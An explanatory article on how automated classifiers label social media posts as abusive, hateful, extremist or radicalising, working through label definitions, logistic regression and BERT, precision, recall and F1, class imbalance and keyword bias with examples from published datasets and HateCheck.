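# Automated detection of abusive and radicalising social media posts: what classifiers can and cannot tell apart

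## The labels, and how a classifier assigns them

Social media companies receive far more posts than their staff could read, so they rely on software to sort them. This software, called a classifier, assigns each post to one of several categories, usually with a score for each. The company may then delete the post, show it to fewer people, or pass it to a human reviewer. Academic researchers also build classifiers, and their work is the main public evidence on how well software can sort posts. The field is fairly young. *Down the Rabbit Hole* (Govers, Feldman and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 51 studies on detecting extremism, radicalisation and politicised hate speech, including 4 from 2015 and 2016 and 25 from 2019 and 2020.

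Researchers use the same few labels in conflicting ways, so readers need to know what a classifier's labels mean before asking how often it assigns them correctly.

### Four labels

An abusive post is rude, insulting or degrading, but does not attack people for belonging to a protected group. "You're a clown and nobody at this club can stand you" is abusive. A hateful post attacks or degrades people because of a protected characteristic, which is an attribute covered by a hate-speech rule, such as race, religion, sex, sexual orientation or disability. "Ruritanians are all thieves, keep them out of our town" is hateful (Ruritania is a fictional country). The two posts are similar in tone, but the second attacks people for being Ruritanian. The first post would also be hateful if the writer added "like every Ruritanian", even though it would still be aimed at one person.

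An extremist post expresses or promotes the ideology of a violent or anti-democratic movement. Suppose a movement called the Grey Banner wants to abolish elections by force. The post "Voting has failed this country, and only the Grey Banner can govern it" is then extremist, although its language is civil. A radicalising post is one likely to draw others towards such a movement, so the label depends on the post's likely effect as well as its wording. For example, "Lost your job and nobody listens? Same here. Come and eat with us on Thursday" is a kind invitation if a soup kitchen posts it, but the same words may be radicalising if a Grey Banner recruiter posts them.

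A person labelling posts has to judge tone for abuse, target for hate, ideology for extremism, and likely effect on readers for radicalisation. A post can fit one of these labels without the others, or several at once. "The Grey Banner will send every Ruritanian home" is both hateful and extremist, though its language is polite. Many classifiers nevertheless have to give each post exactly one label, which the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls hard classification.

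Published work does not keep to this vocabulary. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) uses "abusive language" for anything hurtful that harms or demeans individuals or groups, including hate speech. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, call posts that are rude but not hateful "offensive". Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, started with five labels for bad behaviour: "offensive", "abusive", "hateful", "aggressive" and "cyberbullying". Labellers kept confusing "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive", so the researchers merged them into "abusive". They dropped "cyberbullying" because few labellers chose it and because it means repeated conduct, which a single tweet cannot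 show. They kept "hateful" as a separate label, partly because its definition names the groups under attack.

There is more agreement on hate itself. Davidson and colleagues define it as language that expresses hatred towards a group, or that aims to demean, humiliate or insult its members. Founta and colleagues use nearly the same wording and add a list of attributes. Platforms write longer rules. Meta's *Hateful conduct*, the policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, counts caste and serious disease as protected characteristics, and also age when a post mentions it alongside another one. It covers attacks on people but generally not on concepts or institutions, so "Ruritania's government is a gang of thieves" would normally fall outside it. Meta may also allow counter-speech (posts that answer or condemn hate, often by quoting it) and reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group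 use without hostility, if the writer's intention is clear. If it is unclear, Meta may remove the post.

Meta covers insults to individuals under a separate rule, *Bullying and Harassment*. Under that rule, Meta acts on a post that curses at a private adult only if that adult reports it. The hateful-conduct rule sets no such condition for posts that curse at people for their religion. A program that confuses abusive with hateful posts therefore applies the wrong rule, even when it correctly flags the post as nasty.

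Extremism has two competing definitions. Govers and colleagues quote the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, which defines extremism as beliefs far outside what society broadly accepts. They point out that this would include a peaceful civil rights movement. Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and the European Union instead tie the word to support for politically motivated violence against civilians. The EU describes radicalisation as the process by which a person or group comes to embrace an ideology that accepts or condones violence, so a single post can at most contribute to it. Most of the researchers in the review still used the two terms interchangeably. Only about a fifth of the studies used explicit rules or legal frameworks to define hate speech.

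### From posts to scores

Davidson and colleagues fully describe their system, which is simple enough to follow from end to end. A random sample of posts would have contained too few examples of abuse to learn from, because the prevalence of abuse (the share of all posts that truly belong to the category) is low. Founta and colleagues put it at between 0.1% and 3% of tweets, depending on the label. Davidson and colleagues therefore searched Twitter for words and phrases from Hatebase, a website where internet users had recorded terms they regarded as hate speech. The search led to 33,458 users, whose timelines held 85.4 million tweets. From the tweets that contained a listed term, the researchers drew about 25,000 at random.

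Founta and colleagues instead picked 70,000 tweets at random and added 10,000 that had a strongly negative tone and at least one offensive word. The added tweets were far more often abusive or hateful than the random ones. The abusive and hateful labels account for almost 20% of all judgments in the full collection, and almost half in a comparison set with 10,000 tweets from each part. Either way, the classifier learns from a collection with a much higher share of abuse than the platform itself.

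Davidson and colleagues then hired workers through CrowdFlower, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to label each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The workers saw the definition and a paragraph explaining it, which warned that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. At least three people judged each tweet, and the majority choice became its label. The program trains on these labels, and researchers later test it against them. Tweets without a majority got no label, which left 24,802 labelled tweets. Of these, 5% were labelled hate speech, 76% offensive and about 17% neither.

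CrowdFlower reported an agreement score of 92% for this work. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because people who mostly choose the same common label will often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this. Suppose two annotators each call 10 posts out of 100 hateful, and they overlap on 5. They agree on those 5 and on 85 others, or 90% of posts. But two people who each assigned 10 hateful labels at random would agree on 82% of posts on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, give a range of roughly 0.60 to 0.80 for earlier work on harassment, offensive language and hate speech.

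The third step turns each post into numbers that a program can calculate with. The older method is to count words and phrases. Davidson and colleagues counted single words, pairs and triples, and gave less weight to terms found in almost every tweet. They added a few other measurements, such as the tweet's length, its reading difficulty and whether its sentiment was positive or negative.

They then fitted a classifier, settling on logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight. The program multiplies each count by its weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total z into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). For example, a toy classifier for hateful posts might have a weight of 1.5 for "Ruritanians", 1.0 for "thieves" and −2.0 for "love", with a constant of −2.0. For "Ruritanians are all thieves" the total is 1.5 + 1.0 − 2.0 = 0.5,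 which gives a probability of 0.62. For "I love Ruritanians" the total is −2.5, which gives 0.08.

The program learns the weights from the labelled posts, starting with every weight at zero. For each post, it subtracts its probability from the label (1 for hateful, 0 for not), then changes each feature's weight by that difference times the feature's count times a fixed rate. If the annotators called the Ruritanian post hateful, the difference is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, and with a rate of 0.1 the weights for "Ruritanians" and "thieves" each rise by 0.038. If they called it harmless, both weights fall by 0.062. After many thousands of these steps, the weights settle at values that reproduce the labels about as well as they can. The written definition of hate speech affects the weights only through the labels, which also reflect anything the annotators blurred or misread.

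Newer classifiers replace the counts with learned vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Jurafsky and Martin, in the 2026 draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the best-known example, BERT, a transformer (a type of neural network in which the numbers for each word depend on the words around it). Its developers trained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia by hiding some of the words and making the network fill them in. BERT gives "bank" different vectors in a sentence about savings and one about a river, whereas a word count treats them as the same word. To classify a post, the program puts a special marker in front of it, and the marker's final vector, 768 numbers long in the original BERT, represents the whole post. Researchers then use labelled posts, as before, to train a small classifier on that vector, and they usually adjust the network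 a little as well. They call this fine-tuning.

With three or more categories, the program needs a score for each. Davidson and colleagues trained one classifier per category and gave each tweet the label with the highest probability. Another common method, softmax, converts the raw totals into probabilities that add up to 1. With just two categories, the textbook rule is to apply the label when the score is above 0.5. A platform can choose its own threshold, the score above which it acts on a post, and can set a higher one for deleting posts than for sending them to reviewers.

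A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can also assign these labels without training on labelled posts for the task, because its instructions can define them in ordinary words. One prompt in *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of labelled posts in African languages, defines hate, abuse and neutral language and ends with the question of which one applies to the tweet.

### Reading the results

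Researchers test a classifier on labelled posts that were not used to train it. Davidson and colleagues held back some tweets while they compared methods, but then trained the final model on the whole collection and used it to predict the label of every tweet, so their published scores may somewhat overstate its performance.

The results go into a confusion matrix, a table of true labels against predicted labels. "True" means only that the annotators chose that label. Here is an invented example for 1,000 posts.

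| True label | Predicted harmless | Predicted abusive | Predicted hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 780 | 18 | 2 | 800 |
| Abusive | 14 | 140 | 6 | 160 |
| Hateful | 6 | 22 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 800 | 180 | 20 | 1,000 |

The correct answers, on the diagonal, add up to 932 (780 + 140 + 12), so the classifier is right 93.2% of the time. But it labelled only 12 of the 40 hateful posts correctly. It classed 22 of the others as abusive and 6 as harmless.

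Precision is the share of posts given a label that deserve it. The program labelled 20 posts hateful, and 12 of them were, so its precision for that category is 12/20, or 0.60. Recall is the share of posts in a category that the program labelled correctly. It found 12 of the 40 hateful posts, a recall of 0.30. For abusive posts, precision is 140/180 (0.78) and recall is 140/160 (0.88). For harmless posts, both are 0.975.

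F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R). This is a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two, so a program cannot get a high F1 by flagging almost everything or almost nothing. F1 is 0.975 for harmless posts, 0.82 for abusive and 0.40 for hateful. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, 0.73, so rare categories count as much as common ones. Weighting each F1 by the number of posts in its category returns the average to 0.93, because 800 posts are harmless and only 40 are hateful. Both averages are correct, but a reader who sees only "F1 = 0.93" cannot tell that the program missed 28 of the hateful posts.

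Accuracy is an even worse guide. If the program dropped the hateful category and labelled those 20 posts abusive, it would gain 6 correct answers and lose 12, and its accuracy would fall only from 93.2% to 92.6%. Jurafsky and Martin give a more extreme example, in which 100 tweets out of a million are about a certain brand of pie. A program that always answers "not about pie" is right 99.99% of the time but useless to the pie company, because it finds none of those 100 tweets.

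Moving the threshold changes these numbers without retraining. Suppose the platform treats posts as hateful at a much lower score, so that 60 posts qualify instead of 20, and 24 of the 60 are truly hateful. Recall doubles to 0.60 and precision drops to 0.40. That could be a good tradeoff if human reviewers read the flagged posts. If the software deletes posts automatically, 36 of the 60 deletions for hate would be mistakes.

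## Which categories classifiers separate and which they confuse

The classifier that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017 had an overall precision of 0.91, recall of 0.90 and F1 of 0.90 across its three categories. For hateful tweets alone, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61, so the classifier missed almost 40% of the tweets that annotators had labelled hateful, and more than half of the tweets it labelled hateful belonged in another category. The overall scores are high despite these errors because the classifier got most of the far more numerous abusive tweets right.

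### How a small error rate swamps a rare category

The precision is low largely because abusive tweets far outnumber hateful ones. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a comparison of 38 models that reuses these tweets, counts 1,430 hateful, 19,190 abusive and 4,163 harmless ones, 19 fewer in total than the 2017 paper reports. With a recall of 0.61, the program found about 870 of the hateful tweets. It also put the hateful label on about 5% of the abusive tweets (about 960) and 2% of the harmless ones (about 80). Only 870 of the roughly 1,910 tweets it labelled hateful were therefore hateful, a precision of about 0.46. The published figure is 0.44, and rounding in the percentages probably explains the difference.

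If hateful tweets had been as common as abusive ones and the program had made errors at the same rates, it would have found about 11,700 hateful tweets and mislabelled the same 1,040 others as hateful, for a precision of 0.92. Its recall would still be 0.61, because recall at fixed error rates does not depend on the mix of tweets. The poor precision therefore reflects that mix as much as it reflects the program.

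Davidson and colleagues describe their model as biased towards rating tweets as less hateful or abusive than the annotators did. That is true of the error rates, since the model mislabelled 39% of hateful tweets but labelled only 5% of abusive ones as hateful. However, it used the hateful label more often overall than the annotators did, about 1,910 times compared with their 1,430.

The hateful tweets that the classifier labelled harmless tended to contain no slurs or swear words. One said that anyone who isn't an Anglo-Saxon Protestant has no right to be alive in the US. The classifier also missed kinds of hate that were rare in the collection, such as a tweet calling for Chinatown in Los Angeles to be bulldozed. Its other features, which included sequences of parts of speech, did not prevent these errors.

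The program labelled some tweets abusive that annotators had labelled hateful. Where it was most confident, the annotators had probably made the mistake. One of these tweets merely called curiosity a "bitch". Most of the borderline cases really were hateful, including a threatening antisemitic message to another user, but they lacked the words most strongly tied to the hateful label. Many of the abusive tweets that the program labelled hateful contained several slurs.

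The overall score hardly changed over eight years, even though language models improved. *Beyond words* (Iftikhar and colleagues, 2025) used RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, to turn the same collection into vectors, then classified them with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and reported an F1 of 0.91. However, that figure would hardly change even if a classifier got better at identifying hateful tweets. The paper's survey of earlier work lists a 2020 classifier, built on a smaller version of BERT, with an accuracy of 0.92 on these tweets but an F1 of only 0.75, which is probably a macro average.

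### Is the hateful category hard, or just rare?

The 15 languages in *AfriHate* differ in which category is rare, so the collection can help separate these two possibilities. Native speakers labelled each tweet hateful, abusive or neutral (the equivalent of harmless here). The researchers then took an existing transformer trained on text in African languages and fine-tuned it on each language separately. For six of the languages, the table gives the number of tweets with each label, followed by the classifier's F1 for that category.

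| Language | Hateful | Abusive | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 150 / 0.07 | 2,655 / 0.84 | 2,074 / 0.81 |
| Oromo | 2,293 / 0.81 | 667 / 0.47 | 2,072 / 0.82 |
| Twi | 443 / 0.61 | 3,278 / 0.91 | 180 / 0.22 |
| Zulu | 147 / 0.69 | 1,839 / 0.88 | 2,322 / 0.87 |
| Somali | 388 / 0.31 | 1,404 / 0.67 | 2,868 / 0.81 |
| Hausa | 343 / 0.80 | 2,336 / 0.78 | 3,965 / 0.87 |

In Yoruba the classifier almost never gets the hateful category right. In Oromo, where hateful tweets are the largest group, it does well on them and badly on abusive ones. In Twi, harmless tweets are scarce, and the classifier does worst on those. The link between scarcity and poor performance is even clearer for a second classifier, which the researchers trained on all 15 languages together. The smallest category was hateful in ten languages, abusive in three and harmless in two, and it had the lowest F1 in 14 of the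 15.

Rare categories are harder to classify for two reasons. First, as calculated above, a small share of a large category can outnumber all of a small one. Second, classifiers have few examples to learn from. Each *AfriHate* test set contains at least 100 tweets from every category, which leaves at most 50 of the 150 hateful Yoruba tweets for training and tuning, among about 4,000 others.

The number of hateful tweets does not fully explain the scores. Zulu had no more hateful tweets than Yoruba, but its score was ten times as high. Hausa had fewer than Somali but scored 0.80 against 0.31. In Igbo, the one language that broke the pattern, the all-languages classifier scored 0.91 on the hateful category with only 251 hateful tweets in the collection. Perhaps the hateful tweets in some of these languages resemble one another more closely, so a classifier needs fewer examples to recognise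 them. These per-category scores also come from a single training run per classifier, and with so few hateful examples, another run might have given noticeably different scores.

The researchers also tested GPT-4o, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2024, with twenty labelled examples in its prompt. On hateful Yoruba tweets it reached an F1 of 0.53, against 0.07 for the fine-tuned classifier, and it did about as well as that classifier on the other two categories. So hateful Yoruba tweets did differ from the rest in ways a program could detect, but the fine-tuned classifier was trained on too few of them. The fine-tuned classifier did better on hateful Hausa tweets (0.80 against 0.41) and hateful Xhosa tweets (0.66 against 0.38). Averaged over the 15 languages, GPT-4o's macro-F1 was 0.68, and the all-languages classifier's was 0.74.

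None of these scores shows which categories the classifier confused. An F1 of 0.07 means that the classifier found very few of the hateful Yoruba tweets, wrongly labelled very many others as hateful, or both. Only a confusion matrix would show whether it labelled the missed tweets abusive, in which case a platform might still act on them, or harmless, in which case the platform would do nothing.

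### Where the errors go

*Detecting Hate Speech in Social Media* (Malmasi and Zampieri, 2017) includes a confusion matrix for a smaller collection that Davidson and colleagues also released. Of its 14,509 tweets, 2,399 are hateful, 4,836 abusive and 7,274 harmless. The hateful share is 17%, about three times that of the larger collection. The best classifier, which counted sequences of four characters, labelled 78% of tweets correctly, compared with 50% for always answering "harmless". It did best on harmless tweets and worst on hateful ones, and it most often mistook hateful tweets for abusive ones. It also labelled many abusive tweets harmless. For about 8% of the tweets, none of the 14 versions tried gave the right label.

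Class size has almost no effect on results when a collection's categories are nearly equal, as they are in HateXplain. This collection, released in 2021, contains posts from Twitter and from Gab, a network with little moderation, and uses the same three categories. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested four classifiers on 1,000 of its posts, of which 309 were hateful, 285 abusive and 406 harmless. A logistic regression on word counts and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had been trained on other HateXplain posts. The commercial model GPT-6 Sol and a small open model called Laya had no such training and worked from a written definition.

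| Classifier | F1, hateful | F1, abusive | F1, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, trained | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| DistilBERT, trained | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Laya | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

All four classifiers did worst on abusive posts, by a wide margin. Abusive posts dominated the 2017 collection and helped produce its excellent overall score, but they were the hardest category once they no longer outnumbered the others, perhaps because they can be mistaken for either hateful or harmless posts. GPT-6 Sol labelled 44% of the abusive posts correctly, 42% as hateful and 14% as harmless. Laya labelled 46% as hateful and 32% as harmless.

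The direction of the error therefore varies. Malmasi and Zampieri's program mostly mislabelled hateful posts as abusive, while GPT-6 Sol mislabelled abusive posts as hateful. In both cases the most common confusion was between these two categories. Class size can skew errors, since a program that learns from mostly abusive posts will tend to label posts abusive, but it can't fully explain them when the categories are this similar in size.

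Classifiers for other languages also confuse similar categories. *REGLAT at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts harmful Arabic texts into categories such as bullying, harassment, hate speech and adult content. It labelled 12 bullying texts as harassment, 14 harassment texts as bullying and 7 bullying texts as hate speech. It made the most errors, 55, between texts about harming others and texts about self-harm, which share a vocabulary of weapons and injury. Adult content, which has little in common with the other categories, produced only 8 errors in 657 texts.

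*Retriv at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025), a paper from a 2025 competition on Bangla posts, reports that its classifier often confused abusive and profane posts and tended to miss subtle political hate. For example, one post mocked the members of an election committee and called them idiots. Annotators labelled it political hate, but the classifier labelled it profane.

### Two categories or three

Many researchers avoid the problem by using only two categories, and their scores are higher. The effect depends on which two categories they merge, even when the program's predictions stay the same. The invented confusion matrix in the previous section had a macro-F1 of 0.73 over three categories. If abusive and hateful become one category, the 28 posts that the program confused between them count as correct, so accuracy rises from 93.2% to 96% and macro-F1 rises to 0.94. If abusive and harmless become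 one category instead, macro-F1 falls to 0.69, because confusing hateful posts with abusive ones still counts as an error.

Papers commonly merge the abusive and hateful categories, and often still call the result "hate speech". *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* does this with the 2017 tweets and gets 20,620 "hateful" tweets, although the original annotators had decided that 19,190 of them (93%) were not hate speech. *Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation* (2025) makes the same merger "for simplicity". A high score on such data shows that software can separate hostile tweets from harmless ones, but it is almost no evidence that the software can detect hate speech, since a program could find 93% of the merged category without finding any of the tweets originally labelled hateful.

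Paschalides and colleagues tested models on HateXplain with three categories (hateful, abusive and harmless) and with two, merging abusive with harmless. GPT-6 Sol had a macro-F1 of 0.78 on the two-way task, which used the full test set of 1,924 posts, and 0.60 on the three-way task, which used 1,000 posts. Part of that drop comes from the measure, because random guessing scores about 0.5 with two categories and about 0.33 with three. GPT-6 Sol's score was a little over half of the way from random guessing to a perfect score on the two-way task and about 40% of the way on the three-way task. In the two-way task it found 78% of the hateful posts, and 64% of the posts it labelled hateful were hateful. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same company, found 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it labelled hateful were hateful.

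An Indonesian collection allows a fairer comparison because each tweet has separate yes-or-no labels for hateful and abusive. Widiyastuti, Ariyanto and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of PyCaret AutoML and CNN-BiLSTM*, trained the same type of neural network on each label separately. Of the 13,130 tweets, 5,553 were hateful and 5,035 abusive, so the hateful label could not have been harder because of rarity. On 2,626 test tweets, the network wrongly flagged 233 as hateful and missed 192 that were. It made fewer errors on the abusive label, and its training was more stable. The researchers take this as a sign that open abuse is easier to recognise than hate.

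*An Explainable DistilBERT–BiLSTM–Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (Zia and Malik, 2026) reports that performance does not fall when hateful and abusive tweets are separated, but its three-way figure is unreliable. On the 2017 tweets, it gives an F1 of about 96% with the two categories merged and 97% with all three categories. To balance the categories, the researchers created new examples of rare categories by blending existing ones, and these evidently reached the test set. The three-way test contains 2,872 hateful tweets, twice as many as in the entire original collection. The program missed 900 of them and wrongly labelled 1,048 other tweets hateful. With those 1,948 errors among 8,595 test items, accuracy can be at most about 77%, but the paper reports 96%. On the two-way task, versions without the made-up examples scored 93 to 94%.

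High two-way scores may also reflect differences between data sources. *An Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Approach for Detecting Online Abusive Language* (Ngo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.989 for telling abusive from non-abusive text. The data combine dark-web forum posts about child sexual abuse, chats that include online grooming, and YouTube comments in Urdu written with Latin letters. The Urdu comments supply about 95% of the abusive texts, and the chats about 70% of the non-abusive ones. A program could therefore score well largely by learning to tell these two sources apart. The score also doesn't measure how well the program detects hate speech, which is not one of the categories.

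### Hateful and extremist posts in one collection

Classifiers' better results on extremist posts than on hateful ones mostly come from different datasets, because few datasets label both. Govers and colleagues list the datasets used by at least three of the studies in their review. Most label posts as hateful, offensive, aggressive or neither, and one consists of pro-ISIS Twitter accounts. None has separate labels for hateful and extremist posts. The closest is a set of posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, which annotators sorted into hateful and not hateful. They labelled 1,196 posts hateful and 9,507 not hateful, so even on an extremist forum most posts are not hate speech in themselves. High scores on purely extremist datasets depend heavily on which other posts the researchers chose for contrast, and they can't show whether a classifier would separate extremist posts from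 hateful ones.

Paschalides and colleagues used one collection that comes close. It contains posts that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers, and annotators sorted the hateful ones by type. One type is support for hateful entities, which includes glorifying hateful organisations or attacks and denying atrocities. This overlaps a good deal with extremism, although the collection classes it as a form of hate. The researchers asked several models to label each post as one of five types of hate or as not hateful. The best, a commercial model called Jev, had a macro-F1 of 0.54. DistilBERT, trained on the collection's own labels, had 0.47. Three of these six labels together cover less than 5% of the posts, so their rarity probably lowered both scores.

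The best example of a collection with both labels is *LAHM*, by Yadav, Chandel and colleagues (2023) at the British company Logically. It has separate categories for abuse, racism, sexism, religious hate and extremism. A classifier they trained on English posts reached an F1 of 0.92 to 0.94 on the first four and 0.82 on extremism, the reverse of what the comparison across datasets would suggest. However, only 130 of the 6,305 test posts were extremist, so the lower score may be another case of a rare category doing worse. The test set also had no harmless posts, so it could not show whether the classifier would flag ordinary political talk as extremist.

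The researchers took the other categories from existing hate-speech datasets, but collected the extremist texts from news reports and a counter-extremism database, which quoted members and suspected members of extremist organisations. Extremism still scored lowest, although this difference in source should have made it easier to recognise.

Yadav and colleagues used two versions of their classifier to label about 34,000 tweets, in six languages, that earlier steps had flagged as hateful. The version that read the tweets in their original language labelled 12,681 of them extremist, while the version that read English translations labelled 3,713. For the French tweets alone, the counts were 4,413 and 538.

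## Explanation one: models respond to words and sentence patterns

One explanation for these errors is that classifiers learn which words and phrasings tend to go with each label, but don't learn to recognize what defines hate, which is an attack on people for belonging to a protected group. Abusive and hateful posts share many words and sentence patterns, so such a classifier will confuse them.

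### Two sentences that differ in one word

"I can't stand those referees, they're vermin" and "I can't stand those immigrants, they're vermin" have the same grammar and differ by only one word. Only the second is hateful, because it targets a group defined by national origin rather than occupation.

A program that counts words turns the two sentences into nearly identical lists. The usual measure of similarity, the cosine, is 1 for two lists in the same proportions and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Here it is 6 / (√7 × √7), or 6/7, about 0.86. Counting pairs and triples of words as well, as Davidson and colleagues did, gives each sentence 18 features, 12 of them shared, and lowers the cosine to 0.67.

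The sentences can still get different labels if "immigrants" has a high enough weight. Suppose a toy classifier for hateful posts gives a weight of 4 to every protected group's name, 4 to every insult and 0 to all other words, with a constant of −6.

| Sentence | Total | Probability of "hateful" | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can't stand those immigrants, they're vermin | 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 | 0.88 | Yes |
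| I can't stand those referees, they're vermin | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Those referees are vermin and scum | 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 | 0.88 | No |
| Muslims and immigrants are welcome here | 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 | 0.88 | No |

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. Let g be the weight of a group name, v the weight of an insult, and c the total needed for a hateful label. To get the immigrant sentence right, g + v must exceed c. But then 2g + 2v exceeds 2c, so either 2g or 2v must exceed c, and the program wrongly flags either a friendly sentence that names two groups or a rude one with two insults. Real classifiers reduce this problem by giving negative weights to words like "welcome" and by learning phrases such as "immigrants are vermin", but a phrase helps only if it was in the training posts. This weakness is consistent with one of the errors of the 2017 system, which labelled many tweets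 hateful that were only abusive when they contained several slurs.

Part-of-speech sequences don't help here. Both sentences run pronoun, negated auxiliary, verb, determiner, noun, pronoun, verb, noun, so their cosine is exactly 1. Vargas, Góes and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual-Lexicon Approach for Abusive Language Detection*, tested a cruder version of these features on Brazilian Instagram comments. They counted parts of speech and positive and negative words, then trained four types of classifier on equal numbers of comments from each category. The F1 was about 0.5, no better than chance, both for telling offensive comments from inoffensive ones and for telling hateful comments from other offensive ones. Word counts scored about 0.85 on the offensive task but only about 0.65 on the hateful one. We would expect that gap if vocabulary is a much better guide to rudeness than to hate. However,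 about two thirds of the hateful comments attacked supporters of a political party, which most definitions of hate speech would not count.

A transformer such as BERT can do better, since its vector for "vermin" can differ depending on whether the word refers to referees or immigrants, and a classifier on top can learn that only the second use is hateful. But the network is unlikely to learn this if a simpler rule gives the right label for nearly every training post.

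### Why keyword-collected posts reward reading slurs

Researchers often find training posts by searching for offensive words, and Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, measured how this affects the data. They combined 1,532 slurs from Hatebase with 298 swear words and checked which posts in three collections contained at least one. These counts cover the collection from Davidson and colleagues and a 99,996-tweet version of the one from Founta and colleagues, with spam counted as harmless.

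| Collection | Hateful | Abusive | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, with a keyword | 1,408 | 19,163 | 3,992 |
| Davidson, no keyword | 22 | 27 | 171 |
| Founta, with a keyword | 2,673 | 23,755 | 5,517 |
| Founta, no keyword | 2,292 | 3,395 | 62,364 |

In the Davidson collection, 99% of the tweets contain a keyword, so a program has only 22 examples of hate without one. In the Founta collection, a program that called every tweet with a keyword abusive and every other tweet harmless would be right 86% of the time and have a macro-F1 of 0.57, without ever using the hateful label. The BERT classifiers that Yin and Zubiaga trained on the same data had an average macro-F1 of 0.74.

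Programs trained on either collection also learn to associate keywords more with abuse than with hate. In the Founta collection, 87% of abusive tweets contain a keyword, compared with 54% of hateful tweets. A hateful tweet with a swear word therefore superficially resembles a typical abusive tweet.

Yin and Zubiaga then compared BERT's errors on posts with and without keywords and found the same pattern in all three collections. BERT tended to label abusive and hateful posts harmless when they contained no keyword, and to label hateful posts abusive when they contained one. It also flagged some harmless posts because they contained a keyword, but this was a weaker tendency than missing hateful posts without keywords. These false flags matter for dialects in which such words are common.

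These false alarms were rarest for the classifier trained on the Davidson collection, even though almost every tweet in it contains a keyword. The classifier had nearly 4,000 harmless tweets with keywords to learn from, and the annotators had been warned not to judge by words alone. Collecting posts by keyword is therefore less harmful when the labels don't simply follow the keywords, but it still leaves the classifier with almost no examples of hate in civil language.

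The classifiers did worse on collections they had not trained on. The one trained on Davidson tweets had a macro-F1 of 0.75 on Davidson tweets, 0.63 on Founta tweets and 0.48 on the third collection, AbuseEval. Reliance on keywords probably explains only part of the drop, because the three collections also define their categories differently. AbuseEval's "abuse" category, for example, is much broader than hate speech.

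The same collection shows how hard it is to detect implied abuse. *Exploring Implicit Abusive Speech Detection* (Gerritsen, 2025), a master's thesis, tested models on a version of AbuseEval that separates explicit abuse, implicit abuse and posts that are not abusive. A fine-tuned BERT reached a macro-F1 of 0.60 but only 0.29 on implicit abuse. Qwen2.5, an open large language model, did slightly worse, at 0.52 and 0.25, even with the best of several prompts, which asked it to reason step by step and consider the target. The implicitly abusive posts it labelled as not abusive included sarcasm, rhetorical questions, stereotypes, coded language, and abuse presented as a moral opinion. Qwen2.5 is now old, and newer models may well do better.

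### Tests built from matched sentences

Ordinary test sets can't show whether a program uses the right clue, because the wrong clue usually gives the same answer. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses sentences for which the two clues give different answers. The researchers interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate and reviewed earlier research, then wrote 29 tests, 18 of hateful sentences and 11 of harmless or merely abusive ones. They wrote each non-hateful sentence as a contrast to a hateful one, changing as little as possible. They produced many of the sentences by filling templates with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked every sentence, and their agreement (a kappa of 0.93) was far above the usual range for real posts. After the researchers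 removed unclear cases, 3,728 sentences remained.

They ran the tests on two BERT classifiers, one trained on the Davidson tweets and one on the Founta tweets, and on two commercial systems, including Google's Perspective. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on eight of the tests. GROUP stands for the name of a protected group.

| Example | Correct label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective |
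|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROUP are disgusting | Hateful | 89 | 84 | 96 |
| GROUP belong in a zoo | Hateful | 71 | 61 | 85 |
| No GROUP deserves to die | Not hateful | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| We are a group of GROUP | Not hateful | 21 | 59 | 84 |
| I really can't stand cauliflower | Not hateful | 88 | 85 | 95 |
| You make me sick | Not hateful | 28 | 55 | 85 |
| Artists are parasites to our society | Not hateful | 36 | 60 | 63 |
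| F*cking hell, what a day | Not hateful | 99 | 100 | 98 |

The sentence about artists is the closest to the one about referees, and the Davidson classifier wrongly called about two thirds of such sentences hateful. All three systems failed almost completely on negated hate. Over the whole suite the BERT classifiers were right 63% and 60% of the time, less than the 69% they would have scored by calling every sentence hateful. These results are strong evidence that the classifiers of the time relied on surface features. They almost never flagged harmless swearing, though, so they were not simply reacting to swear words.

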